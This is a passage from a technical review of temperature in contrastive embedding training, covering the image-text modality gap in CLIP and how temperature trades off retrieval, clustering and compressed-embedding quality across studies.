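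Some researchers have proposed replacing cosine similarity when embeddings are bunched together. Parupudi compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on the 19 models and seven datasets. One of the 18 ranks the coordinates within each embedding by size and compares the rankings of the two embeddings, so a single very large coordinate cannot dominate the result.

The alternatives helped when a few coordinates accounted for much of the variance between embeddings. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for 41% of the variance. The best alternative raised the average rank correlation with human judgments by 0.055 across the nine models with this problem, but by only 0.001 across the other ten.

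E5-large belongs to the second group, even though its random pairs have an average similarity of 0.696. Its largest coordinate accounts for only 0.2% of the variance. The embeddings share a large common component, which raises every score, but their differences are spread over many coordinates. Cosine similarity therefore ranks texts about as well as the alternatives. Users of such a model can keep cosine similarity for search and need to adjust only the score cutoffs.

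## Low temperature and the separation of image and text embeddings

CLIP's image embeddings share a large common component, as E5-large's text embeddings do. CLIP's caption embeddings share a different one, so the images and captions occupy different regions of the sphere. This separation is called the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text. It is different from an anchor's gap, which is a difference between two similarities.

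### Measuring the modality gap

The usual measure of the separation is the centroid distance, which is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding and ranges from 0 to 2. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a centroid distance of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO. If the centroid distance is D, the average similarity of positive pairs is at most 1 − D²/2. This limit is 0.66 for CLIP.

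The other common measure is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means the two kinds are thoroughly mixed, and 100% means a flat boundary separates them.

Two sets of embeddings can have nearby centroids and still be easy for a classifier to separate. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, replaced CLIP's text network with a second image network, paired every photograph with itself, and transformed the second network's initial embeddings so that the two sets overlapped. After they trained the networks on 2,048 photographs until the loss was zero, the centroid distance was only 0.06, but the classifier's accuracy at telling the two sets apart had risen from 50% to 100%.

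Such a small distance can separate the two sets only along a direction in which the embeddings hardly vary. If the embeddings were spread evenly in 512 dimensions, their standard deviation along any direction would be about 0.044, and a boundary halfway between the centroids would classify only about 75% of them correctly. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in pretrained image-text models, where most coordinates had nearly the same average for images and texts, a few differed greatly, and two were enough to separate the modalities perfectly.

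### Early evidence from CLIP

Liang and colleagues tested whether the loss favours the separation. They shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other along the line between the centroids, scaled them back to length one and recomputed the loss. At τ = 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the two sets approached each other. At higher temperatures this rise gradually disappeared, and closing the modality gap lowered the loss. They moved each set only as a whole, so other rearrangements might have lowered the loss even at τ = 0.01.

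They also fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO with batches of 64 at six temperatures: 0.01, 0.02, 0.033, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Higher temperatures gave smaller final distances between the image and text centroids, but only 0.1 and 1 greatly reduced or closed the modality gap.

### Two identical networks

Images and captions differ in many ways, so Mager and colleagues replaced them with two altered views of the same image. They made the views from photographs of handwritten digits by rotating, cropping, changing colours and adding noise. Two small vision transformers with separate weights embedded the two views in 48 dimensions. Both networks started from the same weights, so they initially gave the same input the same embedding. Mager and colleagues trained them with InfoNCE on batches of 2,048 at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1.

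| | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.09 | Higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 0.75 | 0.07 | about the same as at 0.09 |
| Accuracy at telling the two networks apart | 100% | steep fall near this value | about 50% |

At τ = 0.01 the two sets of embeddings separated almost as soon as training began. Differences in the kind of data, architecture or starting weights cannot have caused the separation.

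In the similarity histograms at τ = 0.01, positive similarities were well below 1, negative similarities were well above 0, and both distributions were narrow. At high temperatures, positives were close to 1, while negatives ranged from −1 to 1 with an average near 0. Similarities between images of the same digit were also more distinct from those between images of different digits at τ = 1 than at τ = 0.01. A linear classifier still identified the digit with 92.2% accuracy at τ = 0.01, compared with 97.2% at τ = 1.

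### Closing the modality gap in CLIP

Mager and colleagues then fine-tuned a CLIP model on MS COCO with batches of 576. In one run, the temperature was learned, starting at its minimum of 0.01. A second run used a temperature of 0.70. The tables list this value as fixed, but the method description says the temperature rose from 0.01 during training. A third run added loss terms from Fahim and colleagues that reward alignment and uniformity.

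The remaining runs used a new loss that swaps the image and text embeddings for a chosen share of the pairs in a batch before computing similarities. Each positive pair keeps the same similarity, but unswapped images have some images among their negatives, and unswapped captions have some captions. At a share of 1%, the loss swaps 5 of the 576 pairs.

| Loss | Temperature | Centroid distance | Accuracy at telling modalities apart | Image-to-text recall at rank 1 | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
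|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.01, learned | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.83% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE | 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.12% | 49.67% | 15.5% |
| InfoNCE with added terms | 0.01, learned | 0.12 | 80.40% | 76.31% | 43.6% |
| Mixed negatives, 1% | 0.02, learned | 0.12 | 74.32% | 75.82% | 54.0% |
| Mixed negatives, 5% | 0.02, learned | 0.08 | 61.03% | 75.65% | 50.7% |
| Mixed negatives, 50% | 0.02, learned | 0.05 | 54.02% | 75.18% | 46.3% |

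Recall at rank 1 is the share of images whose own caption ranks first. The temperature of 0.70 closed the modality gap but lowered recall by 26 points and ImageNet accuracy by 36. The higher temperature must have caused most of the loss in recall, since swapping half the pairs also nearly closed the gap but lowered recall by less than a point. 0.70 is also far above 0.09, where the separation ended in the digit experiment. The runs therefore do not show how much recall and accuracy would fall if a moderate temperature closed the gap.

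The highest temperature did have one advantage, in detecting objects from the image embeddings. A linear classifier for 80 kinds of object reached an average precision of 70.45%, compared with 18.24% for InfoNCE at 0.01 and 28.89% for the best mixed-negatives run.

Mixing 1% of the pairs raised zero-shot accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 points on Caltech-101, 2.9 on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. The mixed runs started at τ = 0.02 and the InfoNCE run at 0.01, so the higher starting temperature may account for part of the improvement. An InfoNCE run that started at 0.02 would show whether it does.

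CLIP's similarities suggest why so few swaps are enough. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between two random photographs. The centroid distance of 0.82, together with their other averages, implies an average of only about 0.15 between a random photograph and a random caption. At τ = 0.02, a negative with similarity 0.47 has about 9 million times the weight of one with similarity 0.15. A few image negatives would therefore dominate the loss until training spreads the images out or moves them closer to the captions.

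In the digit experiment, mixing half the pairs reduced the centroid distance at τ = 0.01 from 0.75 to 0.09, but the classifier could still tell the two networks' embeddings apart almost perfectly at low temperatures. Accuracy on the digits fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

### Why low temperature leaves room for a separation

A simple model shows when InfoNCE permits a modality gap. Every image embedding has the same component along a direction c_img, and every text embedding has the same component along c_txt. These components account for a share a of each embedding's squared length. The rest varies from item to item and is perpendicular to both directions:

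$$u_i = \sqrt{a}\,c_{\text{img}} + \sqrt{1-a}\;u_i', \qquad v_j = \sqrt{a}\,c_{\text{txt}} + \sqrt{1-a}\;v_j'$$

The similarity of image i and text j is then

$$\langle u_i, v_j\rangle = a\,\langle c_{\text{img}}, c_{\text{txt}}\rangle + (1-a)\,\langle u_i', v_j'\rangle$$

The first term is the same for every pair, so it does not affect InfoNCE. The factor 1 − a shrinks the differences between similarities, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from τ to τ/(1 − a). In CLIP, the average similarities within each modality suggest that a is about 0.5, which has the same effect as raising τ from 0.01 to 0.02.

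The angle between the two common components does not affect the loss. They can coincide, as in a text-embedding model that uses one network for both sides of a pair, or point in different directions and produce a modality gap.

Only the size of the common components matters, and low temperatures allow them to be large. With the 2,047 negatives in the digit experiment, an anchor at τ = 0.01 needs a gap of 0.12 to give its positive 99% probability, so a can be as high as about 0.88. The required gap reaches 1 at τ ≈ 0.08, which leaves almost no room for common components, and the separation ended near 0.09. With the 63 negatives in Liang and colleagues' fine-tuning, the required gap reaches 1 at τ ≈ 0.11. Their modality gap largely closed at 0.1 but not at 0.05.

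Low temperature thus makes a modality gap possible, but the model does not explain why training would produce one.

### Misranked pairs

Mager and colleagues attribute the modality gap to pairs that the network cannot rank correctly, because at low temperature the loss on these pairs falls when all similarities shrink toward their mean. Larger common components shrink them in this way. However, the argument implies only a narrow range of similarities, which the networks could also produce by clustering all their embeddings together, without separating images from text.

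Two experiments support the role of misranking in separating image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues placed six image-text pairs on an ordinary sphere, with two images each closer to the other's caption than to their own. At low temperature, moving the image and text embeddings closer together raised the loss. This effect disappeared when they corrected the two mismatches.

*Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case in which the two common components point in opposite directions. Separating the modalities then has the same effect as raising the temperature, so training widens the modality gap whenever it would raise a learned temperature, as it does at the start of training. In each of 100 randomly initialised CLIP models, the distance between the image and text centroids grew within the first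 ten training steps, by about 0.15 on average.

Fahim and colleagues' experiment also fits. Their pairs were identical images, training ended with zero loss, and the centroid distance grew only to 0.06. Mager and colleagues' networks also started together, but random rotations, crops and noise made their pairs harder to match, and the distance reached 0.75. The experiments also differed in network, dimension and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

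Schrodi and colleagues attribute the problem to an imbalance of information between images and captions. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, so the image network cannot predict which details the caption will include. That would leave many pairs hard to rank even for an ideal network. Their explanation is thus compatible with Mager and colleagues', although the digit experiment shows that a modality gap can also arise when both modalities contain the same kind of information.

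### Starting weights and the falling temperature

Liang and colleagues originally argued that initialisation played a large role in the separation. Even before training, a deep network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, for example, the embeddings of random inputs had an average pairwise similarity of 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so the embeddings from two networks start out separated.

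They tested this by training CLIP from scratch on MS COCO at τ = 0.01. With ordinary starting weights, the distance between the image and text centroids rose from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it rose from 0.04 to 0.75. The initial separation therefore affects the size of the modality gap but is not needed to produce one, as Mager and colleagues confirmed using identical networks.

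Yaras and colleagues add that a learned temperature can keep an existing modality gap open. Once every positive ranks first, training can lower the loss either by bringing the modalities together or by lowering τ. As τ falls, the gradient that would close the gap shrinks. They proved that the centroid distance then decreases no faster than in proportion to 1/(log t)², where t is the training time. In their runs on MS COCO, the centroid distance after training was 0.294 with a learned temperature, and 0.122, 0.033 and 0.019 with fixed temperatures of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.1.

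Holding the temperature τ fixed helps reduce the separation between image and text embeddings only if τ is high enough. In a simplified version of the model, the separation at a fixed inverse temperature β = 1/τ shrinks exponentially at a rate of βe^(−β). The rate is about 0.0005 at τ = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴² at τ = 0.01.

The theory does not match CLIP quantitatively. Its formula relates the separation directly to the inverse temperature, so CLIP's fall in τ from 0.07 to 0.01 should have reduced the distance from 1.19 to about 0.02. The measured distance is 0.82. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but CLIP was trained with Adam, and the separation in a real network depends on many weights rather than one parameter.

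### Is the modality gap part of the best solution?

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) extended Wang and Isola's result to two networks. They proved that with unlimited pairs and any fixed temperature, the best embeddings are evenly spread, with each image at the same point as its paired text, so there is no modality gap. They also derived a gap of zero when each modality has to stay within a cone.

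In their theory, a modality gap remains only if images and texts lie in different hyperplanes. CLIP's embeddings leave some directions unused, and these directions differ between images and texts. This helps explain where a separation can persist, but the theorems apply at every temperature, so they do not explain the transition near 0.09. The theorems also assume unlimited negatives, which together outweigh any positive, so spreading the embeddings further always lowers the loss, even at low temperature.

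With finite data and a learned temperature, many arrangements of the embeddings can reach zero loss. Bangachev and colleagues proved that some of these arrangements must separate images from texts. Suppose there are N pairs in d dimensions, with N at least d + 2. If every positive similarity is above 0 and every negative similarity is below 0, then a plane through the centre of the sphere has all the images on one side and at least N − d of the texts on the other.

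The proof has two steps:

- Any d + 1 images leave at least one text whose own image is not among them. All d + 1 images have negative similarity to that text, so they all lie on the side facing away from it. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 of these half-spaces share a point, all of them do. Some direction h therefore has a positive product with every image.
- It is possible to choose h as a positive combination of at most d images. Any text that belongs to none of those images has a negative similarity to each of them, and so to h.

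With 10 billion pairs in d = 1,000 dimensions, the d possible exceptions are a negligible share of the texts. The theorem concerns separability, not distance, so it is compatible with a centroid distance as small as the 0.06 that Fahim and colleagues report.

Its conditions are restrictive, however. At most d + 1 points can all have negative similarities to one another, so with more than d + 1 pairs, the condition on negatives prevents every image from coinciding with its caption. InfoNCE does not require that condition to approach zero loss. If every image coincides with its caption and different pairs lie at different points, the loss goes to zero with the temperature and there is no modality gap.

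Trained models do not meet the theorem's conditions either. In all eight SigLIP models that Bangachev and colleagues examined, more than 5% of negative similarities were above 0, yet the image and text embeddings were perfectly separable. The theorem predicts this separation, but something other than its conditions must cause it.

### Does the modality gap do harm?

A constant offset between image and text embeddings doesn't harm ordinary image-text search, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Any harm must come from how training arranges the embeddings within each modality, or from uses that compare scores across modalities.

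The evidence on whether a smaller modality gap improves accuracy is mixed. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 image-text models and found that those with a larger gap performed slightly better. Larger models, embeddings and datasets explained this pattern, and after controlling for them, a smaller gap was associated with better performance. That is still a correlation, and narrowing the gap after training did not help. When the researchers set the few coordinates responsible for the gap to zero, the gap shrank but accuracy fell sharply, then only partly recovered as they removed more coordinates.

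Simple shifts also have a limited effect because the two modalities arrange the same classes differently. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours by image embeddings and then by text embeddings. On CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, the two rankings agreed no better than chance.

Liang and colleagues found that the best shift widened the modality gap for CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%, and narrowed it for EuroSAT satellite images, raising accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also made CLIP give offensive labels to photographs of faces less often, for every racial group tested, but lowered overall accuracy from 58.2% to 57.4%. Much larger shifts in either direction made the labels worse.

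Attempts to close the modality gap during training have also given conflicting results. Yaras and colleagues found that a smaller gap was associated with better image-text retrieval but had no clear effect on zero-shot classification. The loss terms that Fahim and colleagues added raised average zero-shot accuracy in their own fine-tuning, but lowered it on all four benchmarks when Mager and colleagues tested them. The different starting points may explain this. Fahim and colleagues had replaced CLIP's final layer with a smaller, randomly initialised one, and their baseline reached only 13% on ImageNet at 128 dimensions, compared with 51.9% for Mager and colleagues' baseline.

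The clearest risk is in systems that rank images and texts in a single list. Yi and colleagues found that CLIP similarities are generally higher within a modality than between modalities. Given a photograph as a search query, such a system can therefore rank many unrelated photographs above the query's own caption.

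## Which temperatures work best for which tasks

Developers usually train a contrastive model once and then use it for several tasks, such as finding the document that answers a question, classifying photographs or grouping similar texts. These tasks need different arrangements of the same items. Romero, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE*, give the example of two questions, "Who was Isaac Newton?" and "Who was the father of Calculus?" The two should be close together when the task is to compare meaning, because both concern Newton, but far apart when the task is search, because neither answers the other.

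### Fine distinctions and broad groups

A low temperature suits search because it pushes each anchor away from its closest neighbours, the items a search engine could mistake for the right answer. *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) explains why a high temperature produces groups instead. A close negative always receives a larger push than a distant one, but there are far more distant negatives, and at high τ their combined push is larger.

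Suppose the similarities of an anchor's negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. At τ = 1, half of the total push falls on negatives with a similarity above 0.01, which is 46% of them. At τ = 0.05, half falls on those above 0.2, which is 2%. At the higher temperature, training lowers the loss mainly by moving whole groups apart. Easily learned features are enough for that, and learning the details that distinguish two members of one group reduces the loss only slightly.

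How much temperature matters for classification depends on the classifier. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) trained networks on time series at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Across six datasets, changing τ altered a linear classifier's accuracy by less than half a point. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each item by its closest labelled neighbour, did better at higher τ. It needs members of a class to be close together, but a linear classifier can separate two classes even when their members are scattered.

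### Search and clustering in text models

The most thorough test of this trade-off in text models is Dinu, Barrett and colleagues' *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training* (2025). They took a 356-million-parameter model that had learned to fill in missing words and trained copies of it with InfoNCE on about 2 million text pairs, in batches of 256, at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4. Below 0.04 they could not train a strong model, probably because of numerical instability.

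The models' retrieval scores on MTEB, a standard collection of 56 English test datasets, fell steadily as the temperature τ rose, while their clustering scores improved. The retrieval score rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results, and the clustering score measures how well automatically found groups match the true ones.

| | τ = 0.04 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
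| Retrieval | 46.7 | 45.9 | 38.6 |
| Clustering | 34.1 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 654 | 623 | 430 |

Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.1 lowers the retrieval score by 0.8 points and raises the clustering score by 3.6. Raising it further to 0.3 lowers retrieval by another 7.3 points and raises clustering by only 1.5. A model that has to do both tasks therefore loses little at 0.1.

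Temperature had less effect on the other MTEB tasks. Reranking, which reorders a short list of candidates, did not depend on τ. Scores for the remaining tasks, including classification, fell slightly as τ rose. The classification result fits the time-series result, because MTEB trains a simple classifier on the embeddings and a trained classifier does not need tight groups.

Dinu and colleagues found that varying training length from 1,000 to 4,000 steps made no major difference to the pattern. Their batches normally took negatives from the same dataset as the anchor, which makes the negatives harder. Mixing datasets lowered retrieval scores from 46.7 to 45.7 at τ = 0.04 and from 38.6 to 35.8 at τ = 0.3, but the trade-off remained.

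Romero and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.03 and 0.06 in a similar model, with batches of 6,144. The lower temperature was better overall but worse for clustering. They then built a model with separate parameters for each task and trained its clustering batches at 0.06 and all others at 0.03. Compared with using 0.03 throughout, the clustering score rose only from 42.82 to 42.89. Retrieval stayed at 0.03 but now took its negatives from a single dataset, and its score rose more, from 46.48 to 47.52. Within this narrow range, the choice of negatives mattered more than the temperature.

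### Shortened and binary embeddings

Storage is a large cost for search engines. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each takes 4,096 bytes. Keeping only the first 256 numbers reduces this to 1,024 bytes, and keeping only the signs of all 1,024 numbers reduces it to 128 bytes. Programs compare these binary embeddings by counting the positions where the signs agree.

Dinu and colleagues compressed their trained models in both ways and measured how much of the retrieval score survived.

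| | τ = 0.04 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with 256 numbers | 43.6 | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| Share of full score kept | 93.2% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Retrieval with binary embeddings | 44.6 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Share of full score kept | 95.3% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Embeddings trained at higher τ keep more of their quality when compressed, but the model trained at τ = 0.3 scores so low before compression that it is still the worst afterward. The practical gain is at τ = 0.1, where the model overtakes the one trained at 0.04 once the embeddings are smaller. Combining both compression methods at τ = 0.1 reduces storage by a factor of 128 but keeps only 87% of the original score.

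Their explanation is that a higher temperature leaves the embeddings with fewer independent directions of variation. The first table measures this by the number of principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by how much the embeddings vary along them) that account for 95% of the variance, which would be 896 for random vectors. With fewer independent directions, the 1,024 numbers in each embedding carry more overlapping information, so dropping some of them does less damage. Dinu and colleagues say they do not know how temperature produces this effect.

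Their remedy is to train with several temperatures at once by summing InfoNCE losses at 0.03, 0.06 and 0.1. They also combined this sum with Matryoshka training, an existing method that applies the loss to the first 256 and 512 numbers of each embedding as well as to all 1,024. A third version used one temperature for each length, from 0.03 for the shortest to 0.1 for the full embedding.

| Training | Retrieval | Clustering | Retrieval, 256 numbers | Retrieval, binary |
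|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three temperatures | 46.4 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Sum of three temperatures, Matryoshka | 46.6 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| One temperature per length, Matryoshka | 46.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| τ = 0.04 only, Matryoshka | 47.2 | not given | 45.2 | 45.3 |

The sums nearly match the best single temperature on retrieval and recover most of the clustering gain. With binary embeddings, fetching the top 100 documents and re-scoring them with the uncompressed query further reduces the drop in score, and the Matryoshka version of the sum then keeps 98.9% of its full score.

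In the last row, Matryoshka training at 0.04 alone does at least as well as the mixture of temperatures on all three retrieval measures, which weakens the case for mixing temperatures in a search engine. The mixture's clear advantage is in clustering, which matters for models that have to do both retrieval and clustering.

### Continuing the training of CLIP

An earlier experiment with image-text models gave stronger evidence against raising τ, though in a different setting. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) studied how to update a trained CLIP model with new material over a sequence of 20 tasks. It measured how well the model learned the new material and how much of its original zero-shot ability it kept. Every pretrained model in the study had finished training with τ at exactly 0.01, CLIP's lower bound.

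In one experiment, training continued from starting temperatures of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Raising the starting temperature from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced zero-shot retention by about 20% and made learning the new material slightly worse. Higher values harmed both much more, and the models eventually performed very poorly.

A sudden change of temperature probably explains much of the damage. Suppose a trained model makes an anchor 0.15 more similar to its positive than to each of 511 negatives. At τ = 0.01, the positive gets more than 99.9% of the softmax weight, so the loss barely changes the embeddings. At τ = 0.1, the same embeddings give it 0.9%, so the loss is high, as it would be for a nearly untrained model, and training starts to rearrange all of them. The temperature could adapt during training, but at Roth and colleagues' base learning rate of 0.00001, Adam would need over 200,000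 steps to bring τ from 0.1 back to 0.01.

The experiment therefore supports keeping the temperature a model was trained with. It does not show that 0.01 is the best temperature for training CLIP from scratch, and it did not test values between 0.01 and 0.1. Mager and colleagues' fine-tuning of CLIP at 0.70 has the same limitation.

### Sweeps across fields

Later sweeps in other fields cover more varied data, though many are small checks that researchers ran to justify a setting. In text search, *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) tested four temperatures on questions that require combining several documents. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) did the same for Vietnamese, starting from a higher temperature. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) used contrastive training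 to decode brain activity.

*TacGen* (2026) paired camera images with readings from a touch sensor. *TractoGraphVLM* (2026) paired text with bundles of nerve fibres reconstructed from brain scans, and used one model for classification, retrieval, captioning and answering questions.

Wang and Liu found that performance on unlabeled images peaked at temperatures of 0.2 to 0.3. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* reports a closely matching result for unlabeled images, and also tested graphs and anomaly detection. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) and *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) trained image networks with class labels.

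| Task | Model or data | Range tested | Best τ | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 356-million-parameter text model | 0.04–0.4 | 0.04 | 46.7, against 38.6 at 0.3 |
| Text clustering | Same model | 0.04–0.4 | 0.3 or higher | 39.2 at 0.3, against 34.1 at 0.04 |
| Search across several documents | Three question datasets | 0.01–0.2 | 0.05 | Sharp drop at 0.2 |
| Vietnamese text search | Text-embedding models | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1 | Large drop by 0.4 |
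| Decoding brain activity | Linear model | 0.02–0.5 | 0.02–0.1 | Stable in that range, worse at 0.5 |
| Finding the touch reading for an image | Frozen image networks, 4,124 pairs | 0.03–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 20% correct, against 11% at 0.03 |
| Four uses of nerve-fibre data | Image-text model | 0.04–0.12 | 0.07 | Retrieval worse at 0.04, classification worse at 0.12 |
| Updating CLIP | Models pretrained at 0.01 | 0.01–1 | 0.01 | About 20% of zero-shot retention lost at 0.1 |
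| Ten image classes, nearest neighbours | SimCLR, ResNet-18 | 0.1–1 | 0.25 | 84.4%, against 80.7% at 0.1 |
| Classifying papers in a citation network | Graph network | 0.1–1 | 0.5 | Score of 67.3, against 58.9 at 0.1 |
| Anomaly detection | ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 0.1–1 | 0.25 | 0.3 points |
| Time series, linear classifier | Six datasets | 0.1–1 | No clear best | Under 0.5 points |
| 10 image classes, with labels | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.07–1 | 0.07–0.7 | About 94%, falling to 86% at 0.8 |
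| 100 image classes, with labels | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.07–1 | 0.2 | 72–73%, falling to 28% at 1 |
| 1,000 image classes, with labels | ImageNet | Not stated | 0.1 | 78.8% for the standard loss |
| Group recommendation | Pairwise loss | 1–64 | 64 | Improves with τ over most of the range |

In all the text results, search works best at a temperature of 0.1 or below. In two of them, the best temperature was the lowest one tested, so the true optimum may be lower still. Image networks trained from scratch mostly do best between 0.1 and 0.5.

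The task alone explains only some of these differences. Dinu and colleagues isolated the task's effect most cleanly, because they scored the same models on both search and clustering. The rule that search needs a low τ holds for large, clean text collections but can fail on 4,124 noisy pairs. In both the touch and nerve-fibre results, the lowest temperature gave the worst retrieval. Even the best touch model ranked the right partner first for only a fifth of the test items, so many pairs were probably hard or impossible to rank. A low temperature would then concentrate training on those pairs.

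### The number of negatives

In theory, batch size has only a weak effect on the best temperature. For the positive to get 99% of the softmax weight against equally similar negatives, its similarity must exceed theirs by 10.1τ with the 255 negatives in Dinu and colleagues' batches, and by 13.3τ with the 6,143 in Romero and colleagues'. Keeping this margin the same in the larger batch would mean lowering τ by about a quarter, for example from 0.04 to 0.03. The temperatures in the table often differ by much more, so batch size can account for only a small part of the differences.

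In experiments, batch size has had little effect on the best τ. *Neural Collapse by Design* trained networks at 11 temperatures and seven batch sizes from 32 to 2,048. Within the good range of temperatures, batch size changed accuracy little. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the batches by factors of four on their artificial graphs, the range of similarities between classes stayed about the same, though the classes became easier to tell apart. This fits their formula, in which extra candidates lower all the target probabilities in nearly the same proportion.

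The number of classes has a similar effect in networks trained with labels, because every wrong class acts as a negative. The widest possible gap is 1.11 for 10 classes and 1.01 for 100, and the gap required by the same 99% rule reaches these limits at τ ≈ 0.16 and τ ≈ 0.11, respectively. *Neural Collapse by Design* recommends similar temperatures, 0.1 to 0.2 for small and medium numbers of classes and 0.07 to 0.1 for larger ones.

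Larger batches can still help or hurt performance at a given temperature. They consistently helped in brain decoding. In the multi-document search study, batches of 40 gave better results than batches of 30 or 50, but these sizes are too close for the number of negatives to explain the difference. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) found that larger batches hurt when training with labels on two classes of very unequal size. Training with labels treats every item with the anchor's label as a positive, so a larger batch adds many positives for the common class, and the embeddings tend to collapse together.

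### False negatives and rare classes

A low temperature does more harm when the closest negatives are false ones, as in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Recommendation systems have this problem because they usually treat every item a user has not chosen as a negative, though the user may never have seen it. *Correct and Weight* (2026) points out that the softmax loss concentrates on the highest-scoring of these items, which can be the ones the user would like, so false negatives can dominate training.

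Whether a negative is false depends on the task. Two photographs of different beagles are false negatives if the task is to recognise breeds, but true negatives if it is to find a particular photograph. A low τ pushes the two photographs apart, which hurts breed recognition but helps with finding a particular photograph. The method in *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) learns a similarity threshold for each anchor and drops the negatives above it. This improved existing methods, but the benefit depends on which negatives are false for the downstream task.

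Better labels can make a very low temperature safer. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) trained search models from five families of language models, all at τ = 0.01. It used training data in which a language model had found and relabelled the false negatives among the hard negatives. The study did not compare other temperatures, so its choice of 0.01 reflects current practice and may not be optimal.

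When classes differ in size, Kukleva and colleagues argue that common classes benefit from a high τ and rare classes from a low one. Their reasoning is that an item from a common class has mostly neighbours from its own class, which are useful to group together, while a rare item needs to stay distinguishable from neighbours that mostly belong to other classes. Kukleva and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, using τ = 1 for anchors from the five most common classes and τ = 0.1 for anchors from the five rarest. This separated the classes better than a single temperature did. With unlabelled data, it is not known which items are rare, so they then varied τ over the course of training instead.

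Adjusting the temperature is a poor way to handle class imbalance in supervised contrastive learning. *A Tale of Two Classes* found that low and medium temperatures did not prevent collapse. Very high temperatures reduced collapse when the imbalance was moderate, but accuracy was still 19% lower than with the paper's modified losses, which worked best at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5.

For data labeled at several levels of detail, *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses a low temperature for narrow classes and a higher one for the broad classes that contain them. At low τ, its loss also concentrates on an anchor's least similar positive. Pulling that pair together is reasonable when both are beagles, but two members of a broad class such as "animal" may have little in common, and forcing them together would not help.

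### The scale of the similarity scores

*Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) reported the best temperature of 64 in the last row of the comparison table. It used a pairwise loss, which compares one chosen item with one unchosen item and divides the difference between their scores by τ. With cosine similarity, that difference is at most 2, so dividing it by 64 would make the loss nearly linear and push all negatives about equally. But recommendation scores can be much larger than cosines. If a model's scores are 100 times as large, a temperature of 64 has the same effect as 0.64 would have on cosines.

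Temperatures are comparable only between models that measure similarity in the same way. Even among models that use cosine similarity, the best temperature depends on the initial embeddings. Text models usually start from a pretrained language model whose embeddings are bunched together, which may be one reason they use lower temperatures than image networks trained from scratch.

### The temperature with the lowest loss

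Lowering the loss and improving a later task can require different temperatures. *TacGen* trained small networks on frozen image features at four temperatures, with three random seeds each. It measured the loss on held-out pairs and how much the touch data improved predictions of contact force and of whether an object was hard or soft, compared with using the camera image alone.

| Temperature τ | Held-out loss | Right touch reading ranked first (of 459) | Gain in predicting force (R²) | Gain in hardness accuracy |
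|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.57 | 11.3% | 0.151 | 2.0 points |
| 0.07 | 3.05 | 18.2% | 0.121 | 2.8 points |
| 0.10 | 3.08 | 20.0% | 0.118 | 2.2 points |
| 0.20 | 3.53 | 20.3% | 0.111 | 2.6 points |

The loss was lowest at a temperature of 0.07, retrieval was best at 0.20, and force prediction was best at 0.03, as measured by R², the share of the variation in force that a prediction explains. The models at 0.03 and 0.20 had almost the same loss, but the model at 0.20 found the right partner nearly twice as often. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between seeds, including those between 0.10 and 0.20 for retrieval and most of those for force.

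When the temperature is learned, training adjusts it to reduce the loss, whatever task the model is for. But Char and colleagues' larger text networks had a lower loss and worse zero-shot scores. Choosing τ for a task therefore requires training models at several temperatures and comparing them on that task, with a measure that does not depend on τ.

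## Losses that vary the temperature or remove it

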